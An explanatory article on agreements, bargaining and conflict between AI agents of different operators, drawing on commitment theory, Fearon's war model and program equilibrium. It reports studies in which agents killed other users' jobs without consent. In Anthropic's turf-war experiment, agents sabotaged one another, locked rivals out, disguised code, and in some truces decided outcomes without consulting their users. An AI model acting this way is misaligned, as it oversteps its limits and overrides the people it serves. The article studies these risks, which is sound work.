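# Agreements between AI systems run by different operators: cooperation and conflict

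## What is an agreement between AI systems run by different operators?

An agreement between AI systems is a set of promises that two or more AI agents exchange on behalf of people or organisations. An AI agent is an AI system that takes actions over many steps, such as sending messages, spending money or running code, with little human direction. Most current agents are built around a large language model. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a study for the Australian government, describes a repeating loop in which the model plans a step, the software around it carries the step out, and the result goes back to the model.

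An agent's operator is the organisation or person that deploys it and answers for it. Its principal is the party whose interests it should serve. The two are often the same, but not always. For example, the company Pine AI runs an agent that handles phone disputes for its users, such as disputes over a bill. Pine AI is the operator and the user is the principal. *Whose Side Is Your Agent On?* (2026), which discusses such products, points out that the person on the other end of the line may have interests opposed to the user's, and may use flattery, pressure or false urgency to get concessions the user never approved.

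Deals between two AI agents are still uncommon. Walmart uses agents from the company Pactum to negotiate with its suppliers within fixed limits, but according to Reid and colleagues, the suppliers' side was still human as of mid-2026. Осипов (2026), in *AI Journey. ИИ-агенты впервые заключили сделку*, reported that an AI agent from Russia and one from India had concluded a cross-border deal, the first of its kind in Russia. Wahba (2026), in *Black Friday will put AI shopping agents to the test*, reported that 54 per cent of adults had used AI for some shopping task, but only 23 per cent trusted it to handle transactions for them.

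### Why separate principals matter

A company that runs several agents can end a conflict among them by rewriting their instructions. When two agents belong to different companies, each company sees its own logs, sets its own goals and can change only its own agent. If the companies want their agents to behave in a particular way towards each other, they have to agree on it or rely on a platform whose rules both have accepted, and on the open internet there may be no such platform.

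Making each agent more faithful to its principal does not remove the difficulty. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025), a survey for the Cooperative AI Foundation, points out that agents aligned with the parties they serve can still come into conflict, because those parties want different things.

*Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen, 2026) gives some idea of how much is lost when people use separate agents instead of sharing one. It simulated groups of 4 to 16 researchers who each wanted a queue of computing jobs done overnight, on a shared budget too small for all the jobs. With Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 as the model, a single agent serving everybody achieved 64 per cent of the best possible value. Separate agents for each researcher achieved 30 per cent when they could message one another and 7 per cent when they could not. The Opus 5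 agents never killed or shrank other users' jobs without consent, but agents built on GPT and Qwen models did so between 3.9 and 7.1 times per run.

Much of the gap seems to have come from nobody deciding whose job should go first, so selfishness does not explain all of it. In the larger groups, many agents never acted at all. Adding a lead agent with instructions to rank jobs by value made groups of four and eight do better than the single agent had. One laboratory can easily fix the problem by appointing a lead, but two rival companies would first have to agree on who the lead is and what counts as value.

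### What agents can agree about

The agreements in question take three forms: exchanges of resources, shared safety standards and joint oversight.

The most familiar kind of agreement is an exchange of resources. For example, one firm's agent buys live share prices from another firm's agent, at a set price per inquiry and with a promised response time. Agents can also trade computing time, as when a research group's agent gives up tonight's slot on a shared machine in return for tomorrow's.

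A shared safety standard is a rule that every party's agents follow so that they do not endanger one another or bystanders. One example is a rule for which way to pull over for an ambulance. Either direction would do, provided that all drivers use the same one. Hammond and colleagues trained one driving model on the American rule of yielding to the right and another on an Indian rule of yielding to the left. When the two shared a road, they failed to clear a path in 31 of 40 simulations, compared with 2 of 40 for models without the special training. The models (versions of GPT-3.5) are old, but the result does not depend much on their ability, because two excellent drivers with opposite habits and no time to talk would also block the ambulance.

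Under joint oversight, the operators agree on who may monitor their agents' dealings and what happens when an agent oversteps. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) proposes contracts between organisations that list the kinds of task one side's agent may request of the other's. The system automatically refuses any request outside the list and logs who made it. For example, if a retailer's agent may ask a supplier's agent only about stock levels, it would be refused if it asked what the supplier charges other shops. The two organisations also choose how much the monitoring system can read: everything, only the outline of each exchange with the values encrypted, or only the binding commitments. The design has not yet been put into practice.

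### Formats, promises and what stands behind them

A message format, an agreement, and whatever makes the agreement hold are three different things, though people who write about agents dealing with each other often confuse them. A format fixes what a message looks like, for instance that an order has fields for the item, price and deadline. Several published protocols for agents do this. But two agents can use the same format correctly and mean different things by it. Reid and colleagues give "deadline" as an example of a field that two organisations may read differently. One firm's agent might take it as the day the goods leave the warehouse, and the other's as the day they arrive. Neither agent would detect the mismatch until the goods were late. Reid and colleagues propose that the organisations define such terms in their agreement, since enforcing a common format cannot do so.

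AI systems can exchange many well-formed messages without reaching an agreement. *Collaboration Contracts for Cross-Organizational Industrial Agents* (2026) describes a procedure in which one agent invites others to work towards a business goal. Those invited may join, decline or suggest another participant, and the participants then draft terms. The draft has no force until it passes each company's own checks. If the talks end before then, there is no contract.

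Computer scientists usually describe what exists once AI systems have agreed as a commitment, following Munindar Singh. His *An ontology for commitments in multiagent systems* (1999) defines a commitment as a relation among four things, C(x, y, G, p), in which the debtor x owes it to the creditor y, within the group G, to bring about the condition p. If a buyer on an online marketplace promises to pay for a box of paper, the buyer is x, the seller is y, the marketplace is G, and p is the seller's having the money. The definition includes the group because the group supplies the norms and hears disputes. Singh's later essay *Commitments in multiagent systems* gives the example of eBay, which might penalise a seller who does not ship.

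In Singh's account, a debtor creates a commitment and discharges it when p comes true. The debtor may cancel it, subject to the group's rules, and the creditor or the group may release the debtor from it. The commitment can pass to a new debtor (delegation) or a new creditor (assignment). Singh held that the terms for cancelling a commitment matter as much as the terms for fulfilling it, because an agent that could never cancel one would be useless in a changing world.

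Whether p has come true depends on the world, not on anyone's state of mind, unless the commitment is about a state of mind. Singh distinguishes committing to make the sky green from committing to make it appear green to the creditor. Similarly, a buyer of software tests should know whether the seller's agent has committed to provide working tests or tests that appear to the buyer to work. *A Social Semantics for Agent Communication Languages* (Singh, 1999) raises the same concern when it objects to defining messages by the sender's beliefs and intentions. Agents from different builders have no common inner workings, so outsiders have no uniform way to establish what an agent believes or intends, but they can check whether a payment arrived. The objection applies equally to language models from rival companies.

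An agreement, on this account, is simply a collection of commitments. Wan and Singh (2005), in *Formalizing and Achieving Multiparty Agreements via Commitments*, define it that way and show how a collection can jam. The buyer promises to pay once the seller ships. The seller promises to ship once the buyer pays. Both may be perfectly sincere, and nothing happens. One way out is to loosen a condition, so that the buyer promises to pay as soon as the seller *promises* to ship:

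C(buyer, seller, C(seller, buyer, ship) → pay)

The arrow means "if the left side holds, then the debtor owes the right side". Once the seller makes that promise, payment and shipment can happen in either order, though this takes some trust. If the buyer and seller don't trust each other enough, the buyer can put down a deposit, or they can use escrow, in which a third party holds the money until the agreed conditions are met.

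Escrow is a way to enforce an agreement, rather than part of the agreement itself. Courts, reputations, deposits and software can all enforce agreements, though how far the law holds an operator to its agent's word is still unsettled. *Proof-Carrying Contracts* (2026) describes a software version of escrow. The client and provider sign one formal contract and entrust it to a third party, whose system checks a proof before it allows any action. The system holds the payment until the provider's agent proves that the agreed work is complete, then pays without asking the client again, so the client cannot withhold money that is due. This requires a definition of "complete" that a machine can check, which is easier to write for a booking than for good advice.

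### From fixed menus to ordinary language

Research on deals between programs is about four decades old. Rosenschein and Genesereth (1985), in *Deals Among Rational Agents*, gave a formal model of promises between agents with different goals, and showed that communication lets such agents coordinate some mutually beneficial activity that they otherwise could not. For a long time, though, people had to decide beforehand what the programs could bargain about. A share-price example from Dang, Shrotri and Huhns, in *Distributed Coordination of an Agent Society Based on Obligations and Commitments*, has six issues: payment method, cost per inquiry, how often the prices update, response time, availability and the cost of the service plan. Each agent uses a formula to score any offer. It starts with the offer it scores highest and concedes step by step.

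Language models let agents propose terms that no designer listed, explain them and haggle over the wording. *Commitment To Cooperation With Self-Negotiated Contracts* (2026) studies agents that write their own contracts, in forms ranging from natural language to program code. Companies could use such agents to bargain with the many small suppliers that are not worth a human negotiator's time. *When LLM Agents Negotiate* (2026) warns that systematic errors would then spread across all those transactions along with the gains, because the agents' offers and acceptances directly set the terms. Ordinary language also brings back the problem with "deadline", which can now arise in every clause.

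### The temptation to defect

Wan and Singh assume that an agent will eventually keep any unconditional promise it makes. The prisoner's dilemma, a game theory puzzle that Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher devised in 1950, shows why a self-interested agent might break such a promise.

For example, the agents of two delivery firms might have promised to swap accurate traffic data. Each agent can cooperate, by sending good data, or defect, by sending junk. They choose at the same time, deal only once, and each tries only to get the best result for its own firm. In each cell below, the first number is what firm A gets and the second is what firm B gets.

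| | B cooperates | B defects |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A cooperates | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| A defects | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

If B sends good data, A gets 3 by cooperating and 5 by defecting. If B sends junk, A gets 0 by cooperating and 1 by defecting. A gets more by defecting in both cases, and the same is true for B. So both defect and each gets 1, although each would have gotten 3 if both had cooperated.

Mutual defection is a Nash equilibrium, meaning that neither agent can do better by changing only its own choice. An agent that switched to cooperating would drop from 1 point to 0. No other outcome is an equilibrium. If both cooperate, either agent can go from 3 points to 5 by defecting, and if only one cooperates, that agent can go from 0 to 1 by defecting. Mutual cooperation is therefore unstable, even though it gives each agent 2 points more than mutual defection. It also gives each agent more than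 taking turns defecting, which would average 2.5 points.

The promise to swap good data doesn't change the payoffs in the table unless breaking it carries a penalty. Without one, each agent still does better by defecting. If each firm puts 3 points in escrow and forfeits them when its agent sends junk, defecting against a cooperator yields 2 instead of 5, and defecting against a defector yields −2 instead of 1. Cooperating is then the better choice whatever the other side does, and any deposit above 2 would have the same effect. This works only if the escrow holder can tell good data from junk.

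### Miscoordination, conflict and collusion

Hammond and colleagues sort the failures of interacting AI systems into three kinds, based on the agents' goals and whether their cooperation is desirable. Miscoordination is failure among agents that share a goal, like the two driving models that both had the goal of letting the ambulance through. They expect such failures to become rarer as AI systems get better at communicating and at predicting one another.

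Conflict arises in mixed-motive games, situations in which the parties' interests partly coincide and partly clash. Hammond and colleagues use the word for any outcome in which some party could have done better without another doing worse. That includes wars, lawsuits and the delivery firms stuck at 1 and 1. Under this definition, an outcome can be grossly unfair without counting as conflict. When one firm cheats and the other is honest, for example, the result of 5 and 0 doesn't count, because any change that helped the honest firm would leave the cheating firm worse off.

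Collusion is cooperation that succeeds at other people's expense, usually in secret. You can't identify it from the payoff table, which lists only the players' payoffs. Suppose the two agents set prices for rival shops, and "cooperate" means keeping prices high. Each agent still gets 3 when both cooperate, but that gain now comes from customers, who would be better off if both agents defected.

Hammond and colleagues note that conflict and collusion could both get worse as AI improves, because they result from the agents' incentives rather than a lack of skill. In the table above, even a highly skilled negotiator gets 5 for defecting against an honest partner and 3 for keeping its word.

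## Why do AI systems end up in conflict when a deal would leave both better off?

The delivery firms stuck at 1 point each could have had 3. Wars are wasteful in the same way, on a far larger scale. Both governments know beforehand that a war will destroy lives and money, and they could avoid those losses by agreeing at the start to whatever settlement the war would end in. In *Rationalist Explanations for War*, the political scientist James Fearon (1995) asked what stops them. He wrote about states, but he noted that legal scholars reason the same way about lawsuits that go to trial when the parties could have settled. The argument applies equally well to AI agents competing for a contract, a budget or a server.

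### The bargaining range

Suppose the agents of two firms, A and B, are disputing a block of computing time worth 100. They can agree to split it, or they can fight and the winner takes all of it. Fighting might mean a lawsuit, a bidding war or sabotage. A would win with probability 0.6, and a fight would cost each side 15.

On average, A gets 0.6 × 100 − 15 = 45 points from fighting, and B gets 0.4 × 100 − 15 = 25. Both sides therefore do better with any split that gives A more than 45 and B more than 25, which means A gets between 45 and 75. Fearon calls this the bargaining range. It is 30 points wide because the two sides together save 30 points by not fighting.

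More generally, let the prize be worth 1, let p be A's chance of winning, and let c_A and c_B be the two sides' costs of fighting. The bargaining range for A's share runs from p − c_A to p + c_B. If A is stronger, it can insist on a larger share, but as long as fighting costs something, both sides prefer some split to fighting.

This result undermines some familiar explanations of war. One is that a side fights because it expects to gain more than it loses. If A holds only 20 of the 100 points, it would gain by fighting, which brings it 45 on average. But B would do better to hand A another 30 points and keep 50 than to fight and end up with 25 on average. Another common explanation is that states fight because no world government stops them. Fearon replies that this explains why they can fight, but not why they would choose a fight that leaves both worse off than a deal would.

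The result depends on three assumptions: the two sides know that there is one true probability of winning, neither enjoys gambling for its own sake, and they can divide the prize as finely as they like.

### Private information and reasons to misstate it

Now suppose A believes its chance of winning is 0.8, while B puts A's chance at 0.4. A expects 80 − 15 = 65 from a fight and won't accept less. B thinks its own chance is 0.6, so it expects 60 − 15 = 45 and will offer A at most 55, which means no split satisfies both. This happens whenever the gap between the two estimates (here 0.4) is larger than the combined costs as a share of the prize (here 0.3).

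If the two sides disagree about the odds, at least one must be wrong, and both should be able to see that. Fearon, following the economist John Harsanyi, holds that two fully rational parties with the same information would arrive at the same estimate. (Two models from different developers might well draw different conclusions from the same evidence, but Fearon would count that as a limit on their rationality.) If they disagree, one must know something the other doesn't, and they could pool what they know, agree on the odds and find a deal. So ignorance alone does not explain the fight, and something must also keep them from sharing what they know.

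Fearon argues that each side wants to avoid a fight but also wants a good deal, and wanting a good deal gives it a reason to bluff or hide things. Before Russia and Japan went to war in 1904, Russia's leaders were almost certain that they would win. Japan's chief of staff gave Japan a fifty-fifty chance if it attacked at once. The Japanese had better intelligence and knew more about how good their own army was. But the Russians would have had no reason to believe them if they had said their army was strong, and explaining how they planned to win would have made winning less likely.

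Two sides can also fight when they agree on the odds. Suppose both put A's chance of winning at 60 per cent, but A doesn't know what a fight would cost B. A thinks there is an 80 per cent chance the cost is 15 and a 20 per cent chance it is 5. A makes a single demand, and B either accepts it or fights.

- If A demands 65, B accepts whatever its costs are, because it could get no more than 35 by fighting.
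- If A demands 75, B accepts if its costs are high and fights if they are low. A gets 75 in the first case and an average of 45 in the second, so it can expect 0.8 × 75 + 0.2 × 45 = 69.

Since 69 is more than 65, A demands 75 and accepts a one-in-five chance of a fight.

A learns nothing if B simply says that its costs are low. B would say the same if they were high, because A demands less from an opponent with low costs. Fearon proves a version of this in his model, where an announcement that involves no sacrifice or risk for the sender changes neither A's demand nor the risk of war. In July 1914, for example, Russia warned Germany that it would not tolerate an attack on Serbia, but the German foreign secretary had already written that there was "certain to be some blustering in St. Petersburg". To be believable, a warning has to involve a sacrifice or risk that a bluffer would not accept.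 Governments therefore mobilise troops or stake their reputations, and these steps can lead to war.

An AI agent that bargains by text message is in B's position. Any buyer's agent can write "My principal will walk away above this price", and has a reason to, whether or not it is true.

### Promises that nobody can rely on

Two sides that know everything about each other may still fight. Fearon gives the example of two gunslingers. Each would most like to shoot the other in the back, but would rather both live in peace than risk death in a gunfight. They could agree to leave each other alone, but without a sheriff to enforce the agreement, neither can trust the other to keep it. Repeated dealings often help people cooperate, but they don't help here because a dead gunslinger cannot retaliate.

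The same problem can arise in the dispute over computing time. Suppose that A would win with probability 0.8 if it struck first, 0.4 if B struck first, and 0.6 if both attacked at once. A can expect 65 from a surprise attack, and B can expect 45 from one of its own. These same figures ruled out a deal when both sides were overconfident, but here neither side is mistaken. An open fight would bring them 45 and 25, so both would do far better with a split of 60 to 40. But under that split, either side could gain 5 points by attacking without warning. Fearon doubts that states often face a first-strike advantage this large. He thinks that it usually just narrows the bargaining range, which makes the other causes of war harder to overcome. The advantage may be greater for software agents, since an agent that controls a shared machine might lock its rivals out before they can respond.

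Language models respond to this kind of incentive. In *Multi-Agent Strategic Games with LLMs*, Chupilkin (2026) had copies of the same model play a game in which each chose, every round, to attack or do nothing. Any attack ended the game. The outcomes ranked as in the delivery firms' prisoner's dilemma, with attacking in place of defecting. Four models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google played a total of 80 games under each set of rules. In the basic version, 52 of the 80 games (65 per cent) ended in an attack, 51 of them in the first round.

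When Chupilkin told the models that the game would last exactly ten rounds, all 80 games ended in an attack. Many of the models' written explanations worked backwards from the end: there is no reason to hold back in the last round, so there is none in the round before it, and so on to the first. When the models did not know how many rounds remained, letting them exchange messages cut the share of games with an attack to 42.5 per cent, a larger effect than one might expect from messages that bound nobody. The likely reason is that, with no known last round, both sides had future rounds of peace to lose, and the messages helped them settle on keeping the peace.

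Promises are also hard to rely on when the balance of power is about to change. Suppose 100 points are at stake this year and another 100 next year, and whoever wins a fight takes everything from then on. A would win a fight this year with probability 0.3. Next year, after its operator installs a better model, it would win with probability 0.8. Each side still loses 15 points if they fight.

By next year, B could expect only 0.2 × 100 − 15 = 5 from a fight, so A will be able to keep 95. If B stays peaceful, the most it can get is all 100 points this year and 5 next year, for a total of 105. If it fights now, it can expect 0.7 × 200 − 15 = 125. B therefore attacks, even if A offers it all of this year's prize.

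In a better deal, B would take this year's 100 points and 40 of next year's. B would get 140 and A would get 60, which is more than the 45 A can expect from the fight. But A would have to hand over the 40 points next year, when B could no longer force it to hand over more than 5. As Fearon points out, B would attack to avoid the peace it would have to accept later, even without greed or misunderstanding. One remedy is for the rising side to give up part of its new strength. Powell (2006) argues that large, rapid shifts in power underlie several kinds of war that scholars had treated separately, including wars that begin with a first strike. AI agents seem more exposed to such shifts than states are, because an operator can replace an agent's model in an afternoon.

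### Indivisible stakes

Some prizes seem impossible to split. If two companies' agents want the same web address, half of it is worth nothing to either. Fearon accepts that this could in principle cause a war between rational states, but he finds it the least convincing of his explanations because the parties can pay each other, bring other issues into the deal, take turns or draw lots. He mentions Mafia bosses who avoided wars by using lotteries to allocate construction contracts among families.

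In the computing example, both sides would prefer a lottery to a fight. If A gets the whole block with probability 0.6, it expects 60 and B expects 40, again more than the 45 and 25 they expect from fighting. But if B loses the draw, it has nothing and could still expect 25 from a fight. The lottery prevents a fight only if something makes the loser accept the result, so the problem with an indivisible prize is also a promise that nobody can rely on. Powell argues against Fearon that even when the prize is indivisible, both sides prefer some agreements to fighting but have no way to enforce them. To enforce the result of a lottery, two AI agents could hand the web address to an escrow service before the draw.

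### Clashing demands and a taste for conflict

The Center on Long-Term Risk, which studies how advanced AI systems might come into conflict, has extended this list of causes. Jesse Clifton's *When would AGIs engage in conflict?* considers artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that can match people at most kinds of thinking. Clifton adds miscoordination to Fearon's causes and argues that, except in a few implausible cases, only these causes can lead rational agents to one outcome when they would all prefer another.

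Clifton uses "miscoordination" more broadly than Hammond and colleagues, who reserve it for agents that share a goal. The central example is a pair of incompatible commitments. Suppose that A binds itself to accept no less than 70 of the 100 points, and B, before it learns of this, binds itself to accept no less than 50. Each demand is reasonable by itself, because meeting it would leave the other side better off than a fight would. But the demands add up to 120. Neither agent has lied, and they fight because both keep their commitments. Such clashes are more likely when agents rush to commit before the other side does.

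An agent may also have preferences that make fighting more attractive. If it wants only to harm its opponent, no deal is better for it than a fight. Clifton considers this unlikely, but milder spite also makes deals harder to reach. If A values the damage to B at 10 points, A's net loss from a fight falls from 15 points to 5, and the least it will accept rises from 45 to 55. If B feels the same way, the most it will offer A falls from 75 to 65. The range of deals that both would accept shrinks from 30 points to 10, so a much smaller disagreement about the odds can eliminate it. A liking for risk has a similar effect.

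AI systems could become spiteful without anyone intending it. Clifton suggests that this could happen in training that rewards an agent for scoring higher than its opponents, because the agent can then raise its reward by harming an opponent as well as by improving. An AI system that learns from human choices might also pick up biases that lead people into fights they later regret.

### Would more capable systems find a way out?

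There is a good case that AI systems would reach a deal that leaves both better off. An AI system might be able to come close to proving that it is not bluffing, for instance by disclosing its source code, whereas people cannot show others their thoughts directly. Clifton describes how AGIs could let their opponents inspect copies of them until the opponents understood the AGIs' commitments. AGIs could also carry out a treaty by jointly building a new AI system whose goal is to follow it.

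In the one-demand game above, A and B would never fight if a low-cost B could prove that its costs were low. It would do so, because A would then demand 65 instead of 75. A could infer that a B that offered no proof had high costs, so A would demand 75 and B would accept. Economists call this unravelling, because each party that proves its strength makes those that stay silent look weaker.

Disclosure can fail when proof would give away a weakness, as it would have for Japan in 1904. For such cases, Clifton suggests that the two agents let copies of themselves inspect one another and report back only what the bargain requires. According to Clifton, agents that can disclose information on conditions like these and make binding promises always have a peaceful solution that wastes nothing.

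That says what would be possible for agents with these abilities. Clifton gives three reasons why capable systems might fight all the same:

- **Competitive pressure.** Designing a more transparent successor may take time, and an agent that stops to do it could fall dangerously behind its rivals.
- **The order in which abilities arrive.** AI systems may be able to start destructive conflicts well before they can redesign themselves or examine one another's inner workings. In that period they would be little better than people at proving what they know and keeping promises.
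- **Limits on computation.** The only way to learn how far a very complex system would go in a fight may be to run expensive simulations of it. It may also be hard to check that what it discloses is genuine.

Another difficulty is that agents can make incompatible commitments, which greater credibility does not prevent. A and B fought over their demands of 70 and 50 because both could bind themselves. Agents could promise in advance to bargain again under different rules if their demands clash, but they would have to think of this before making the demands. Clifton also warns that a partial improvement might be worse than none. For example, an agent whose threats become somewhat more believable may make more threats, and so carry out more of them.

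Better alignment would not be enough to prevent these conflicts, since aligned agents can still serve parties who want different things. *Coordination challenges for preventing AI conflict* argues that developers cannot safely leave this problem to their systems. On this view, developers are better placed than their systems to coordinate, but may still fail to do so.

The optimists and Clifton mostly agree about what ideal agents could do. They differ mainly on the order in which abilities will arrive, and the evidence so far favours Clifton. Agents can already do serious damage to one another's work, while mutual inspection of copies remains a proposal.

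### Three agents with incompatible instructions

Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (August 2026) describes an experiment on what agents do when their instructions clash. The researchers ran three copies of the same Claude model, each on its own virtual machine. They told one copy to rewrite a Python program on a fourth machine in Rust, another to rewrite it in Go and the third to rewrite it in TypeScript. At the start, none of the copies knew that the others existed. Each episode lasted four hours, and the researchers ran 120 episodes for each of several models. The idea came from similar behaviour that Anthropic had seen in real use.

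Anthropic says it consistently saw a "turf war" between the agents and that every model it tested took part, but it gives no percentage for sabotage. The agents noticed that something was undoing their work, assumed it was deliberate, and began to sabotage one another while protecting their own changes. They cut off one another's access, shut down one another's programs and disguised the code that did so. The attacks became more aggressive over time.

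Fearon's theory doesn't fit this opening phase very well. The agents had private instructions that were worth sharing and no obvious reason to hide them. A message on the shared machine asking who else was working there, and why, might have cleared up the misunderstanding. Fearon sets such cases aside because rational parties would ask. These agents didn't ask, and mistook their conflicting instructions for hostility.

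How the fights ended depended heavily on the model. Anthropic counted an episode as a truce if all three agents agreed to a resolution. Claude Mythos 5 reached a truce most often, in 98 per cent of episodes. Most episodes with the older Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 either ended with one agent locking out the others or never ended. In some others, all but one agent gave up. Anthropic blames the older models' failures on their inability to consider what the other agents were trying to do.

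In many of the truces, the agents worked out that they had conflicting orders, wrote apologies, removed their harmful code and asked for a human to step in. One Opus 4.8 agent wrote that its peers had "behaved with integrity" and that it had "behaved badly".

More capable models are not always more peaceful. In some episodes, Mythos 5 and the related Mythos Preview locked the other agents out before reversing this and making a truce. Anthropic observes that models that are better at carrying out tasks can also take forceful action more quickly. Even with a 98 per cent truce rate, agents can therefore do a good deal of damage before they reach a truce. If the locked-out agent had been handling live orders for a business, a later apology would not have recovered the lost sales.

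The truces also did less for the users than one might hope. In several episodes with Mythos 5, the agents held a contest in which they compared the program's performance in each language, and the winner kept the program. This is a sensible way to allocate an indivisible prize, and the losers accepted the result even though nothing forced them to. But the contest was not entirely neutral. In the episode that Anthropic describes in detail, the Rust agent had reasoned that Rust would probably win, called its own proposal "self-serving but genuinely principled", and reminded itself not to appear to be choosing a measure because it favoured Rust. The Go and TypeScript agents lost and gave up on what their users had asked for.

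For those two users, the result was the same as if the Rust agent had locked their agents out, except that it took less effort. They might have been happy to switch to Rust, or had good reasons to refuse, but the agents decided without asking them. A truce that ended in a request for human help left that choice to the users. When Fearon's puzzle is applied to agents acting for other people, "better off" has to mean that the principals are better off, and an agreement that ends the agents' fight may not achieve that.

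### Copies of one model and agents of different operators

The situation is realistic. According to *Decentralized Multi-Agent Coordination and Communication in Shared Codebases* (2026), programmers on large software projects commonly each give work to their own coding agent, and these agents may not know about one another. The researchers created the contradiction deliberately, however, so the results show how such a conflict develops once it exists but not how often it arises.

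It is less clear what would change if the three agents ran on different companies' models. Anthropic notes that agents in the real world "won't all be Claudes" and will have more varied backgrounds. Copies of the same model closely resemble one another. In another Anthropic experiment, 18 of 30 agents gave their separate branches of a project the same name.

The similarity between copies probably makes truces easier, because when one copy proposes a contest that sounds fair, the others share its idea of what is fair. *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (2026) compared how often 16 models cooperated with copies of themselves and with other models. Most cooperated with other models about as often as with copies, or less often.

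But similarity can also cause conflict. *Do LLMs Beat Nash?* (2026) found that copies of a model tend to do well in games where both must choose the same action, and badly in games where they must choose different ones. The turf war was closer to the second kind, since one agent could go ahead only if the other two stood aside. In another Anthropic experiment, agents with no means of coordinating all tried to get their jobs into a system with limited capacity by sending constant requests. In one run they made 2.4 million requests, of which the system accepted 117. A more varied group might have jammed the system less.

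Mixed groups do not always do worse, at least when everyone has the same goal. *Sparks of Cooperative Reasoning* (2026) tested teams of models at Hanabi, a card game in which all players win or lose together. Teams that combined a stronger and a weaker model scored somewhere between what each model scored when playing with copies of itself, though the evidence is preliminary.

When goals conflict, the outcome depends heavily on which models meet. Chupilkin found that 96.3 per cent of games between copies of GPT-5 ended in an attack, compared with 32.5 per cent of games between copies of Anthropic's Sonnet. These are older models, but *Collective cooperation without individual fidelity in LLM agents* (2026) also found that models facing identical incentives cooperated at markedly different levels. A truce, in Anthropic's sense, requires every agent to agree, so a single model that keeps fighting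 can prevent it. The 98 per cent figure is therefore probably too high to expect from a mixed group of models.

The copies also had an advantage unrelated to their model. Once they understood the situation, they had little to gain by hiding their instructions from one another. Agents for rival firms will often have more to gain from secrecy. If one firm's agent has orders to finish by Friday at any price, revealing them would ruin its bargaining position, so it has a reason to hide them, as in the situation Fearon described.

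## Can one AI system show another how it will behave?

When one delivery firm's agent promises to send good traffic data, the other firm's agent has little reason to believe it, because the first agent would still gain by breaking the promise. The promise would be more credible if the agent could show the code that will make its decision, and if that code sent good data only to agents that do the same. Research on this idea began with very simple programs, and most of the solid results are still about them.

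### Programs that cooperate only with exact copies

In *Program Equilibrium*, Tennenholtz (2004) changed the prisoner's dilemma so that each player submits a computer program instead of choosing a move. Each program can read the other's text before it cooperates or defects. Two programs form a program equilibrium if neither player could do better by submitting a different program while the other program stays the same.

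Tennenholtz's program for the prisoner's dilemma cooperates if the other program's text is identical to its own and defects otherwise. If both delivery firms submit it, both programs cooperate and each firm gets 3. If firm A submits anything else, B's program defects, so A gets 1 at most. Neither firm gains by switching, even though they deal only once and no court enforces an agreement.

The same method can support lopsided bargains. Suppose both programs specify that A always cooperates and B cooperates 60 per cent of the time. A then averages 0.6 × 3 = 1.8 points, and B averages 0.6 × 3 + 0.4 × 5 = 3.8. A still has no reason to switch, because any other program would earn it at most 1 point. Tennenholtz proved that programs of this kind can sustain any achievable outcome that gives each player at least what it could guarantee itself if the others tried to minimize its score. Readable code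 can therefore make many different deals hold, so the players still have to agree on one.

The obvious weakness is that the programs must match exactly. In an interview with Filan (2026), *Caspar Oesterheld on Program Equilibrium*, Oesterheld, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University, explained that both programs defect if one contains an extra space or states the rule the other way round, as "if the programs differ, defect; otherwise cooperate". Barasz, Christiano and colleagues (2014), in *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma*, compare a population of such programs to "an all-out war between incompatible cliques". Two firms that write their agents separately would have to agree on every character of the text, and agree again after every update.

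### Cooperation by proof

Barasz and colleagues wanted a program that responds to what its opponent does, however the opponent's code is written. Their FairBot searches for a mathematical proof that the opponent will cooperate with it. It cooperates if it finds one and defects otherwise. As long as the proof system never proves anything false, FairBot never cooperates with an opponent that defects against it.

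It is much less clear what happens when two FairBots meet. Each cooperates only if it can prove that the other will, which looks like a circle, and mutual defection seems just as consistent as mutual cooperation. Löb's theorem, a result in mathematical logic, settles the matter. It applies to any proof system that can handle basic arithmetic. If such a system can prove "if P is provable, then P is true", it can also prove P. The argument then runs as follows:

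1. Let P be the statement "FairBot cooperates with FairBot".
2. Suppose P is provable. FairBot's search would find the proof and FairBot would cooperate, so P would be true.
3. Step 2 follows from FairBot's code alone, so the proof system can prove "if P is provable, then P is true".
4. By Löb's theorem, the system can prove P.
5. Both FairBots find the proof and cooperate.

Two FairBots can cooperate even if they are written in different programming languages. They also don't need unlimited time. In *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents*, Critch (2016) showed that they still cooperate when each checks only proofs up to a fixed length, provided the limit is high enough. According to *Math for AI safety* (2026), a computer has checked the argument for this kind of cooperation.

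The outcome depends on what the program tries to prove. If it searched for a proof that its opponent defects, and defected when it found one, then by the same theorem, two copies would defect against each other.

FairBot also cooperates with a program that always cooperates, although it could safely defect and get 5 points instead of 3. Barasz and colleagues therefore designed PrudentBot, which cooperates only if it can also prove that its opponent would defect against a program that always defects. PrudentBot cooperates with FairBot and with copies of itself, but defects against the program that always cooperates.

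These proofs are practical only when the opponent's code is simple or its author wants to make it easy to analyse. Glass (2026), in *The Open-Strategy Dictator Game*, calls formal verification of a general program written by an adversary "hopeless in practice". Glass describes a 2013 tournament in which arbitrary programs received each other's code, and the top three finishers ignored it and played at random.

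### Simulating the opponent

A program could also run its opponent's code and copy what the opponent does. But if both programs do this, A's program simulates B's, which simulates A's, and so on forever. In *Robust program equilibrium*, Oesterheld (2018) proposed a program that avoids this loop. It cooperates outright with a small probability e, and otherwise simulates the opponent playing against it and copies the result.

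Suppose both delivery firms submit this program with e set to 0.05. At each level of simulation, the program has a 5 per cent chance of cooperating without starting another simulation. The chance that the process is still running after n levels is (1 − e)ⁿ, which is about 0.6 per cent after 100 levels and approaches zero as n grows. On average, the process takes about 1/e levels, or 20.

The process can only end with a program that cooperates outright. Each program above it then copies the move of the one below, up to the real decision. The two firms' programs therefore always cooperate, and each firm gets 3.

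Now suppose firm A submits a program that always defects. B's program cooperates outright with probability e, and A gets 5. The rest of the time B's program simulates A's, sees it defect and defects too, so A gets 1. On average A gets

5e + 1 × (1 − e) = 1 + 4e

If e is 0.05, that is 1.2 points. For any e below one half, A gets less than the 3 points it would get by submitting Oesterheld's program.

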